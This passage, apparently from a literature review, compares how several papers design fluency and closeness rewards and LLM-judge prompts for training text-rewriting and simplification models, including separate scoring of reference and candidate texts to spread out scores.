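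*Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (2025) compares rewritten text with the original to measure content, but calculates fluency from the output's perplexity alone. The fluency score therefore can't penalise differences from the original, though it favours predictable prose. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which trains a model to paraphrase questions, uses a judge only to decide whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning. Paraphrases that fail get no reward. Those that pass get a higher reward for differing from the others in their group, but nothing extra for staying close to the original's wording.

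An LLM judge can also score fluency without seeing the original text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt in which the judge picks the more fluent of two responses and must not penalize plain, simple or unusual prose if it is grammatical and easy to read. That instruction would suit a simplifier for beginners, although Re-RIGHT's prompt already includes a similar one about simple text.

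Some tasks call for staying close to the source. A system for correcting Chinese spelling, described in *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction* (2025), should change only what is wrong. Its score adds a measure of fluency and subtracts the distance from the source, so a developer can see how much closeness counts and adjust it. In *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025), the LLM judge that picks the training pairs still sees the source, but written guidelines set how much change to reward. One set of guidelines favours minimal edits that replace difficult words, and another encourages broader changes to sentence structure.

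If the judge doesn't see the original, its scores may bunch near the top of the scale. *QUEST* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, found that about half of the responses scored close to 1 when the judge had no reference report. GRPO provides little training signal when the scores in a group are nearly all the same. QUEST therefore scores the reference report and the candidate separately against the same criteria, so a candidate with a different structure or style can still beat the reference. A simplifier's judge could likewise score the original and the rewrite in separate calls. The original's score would then give it a fixed point on the scale, and the judge would not see the two texts side by side.
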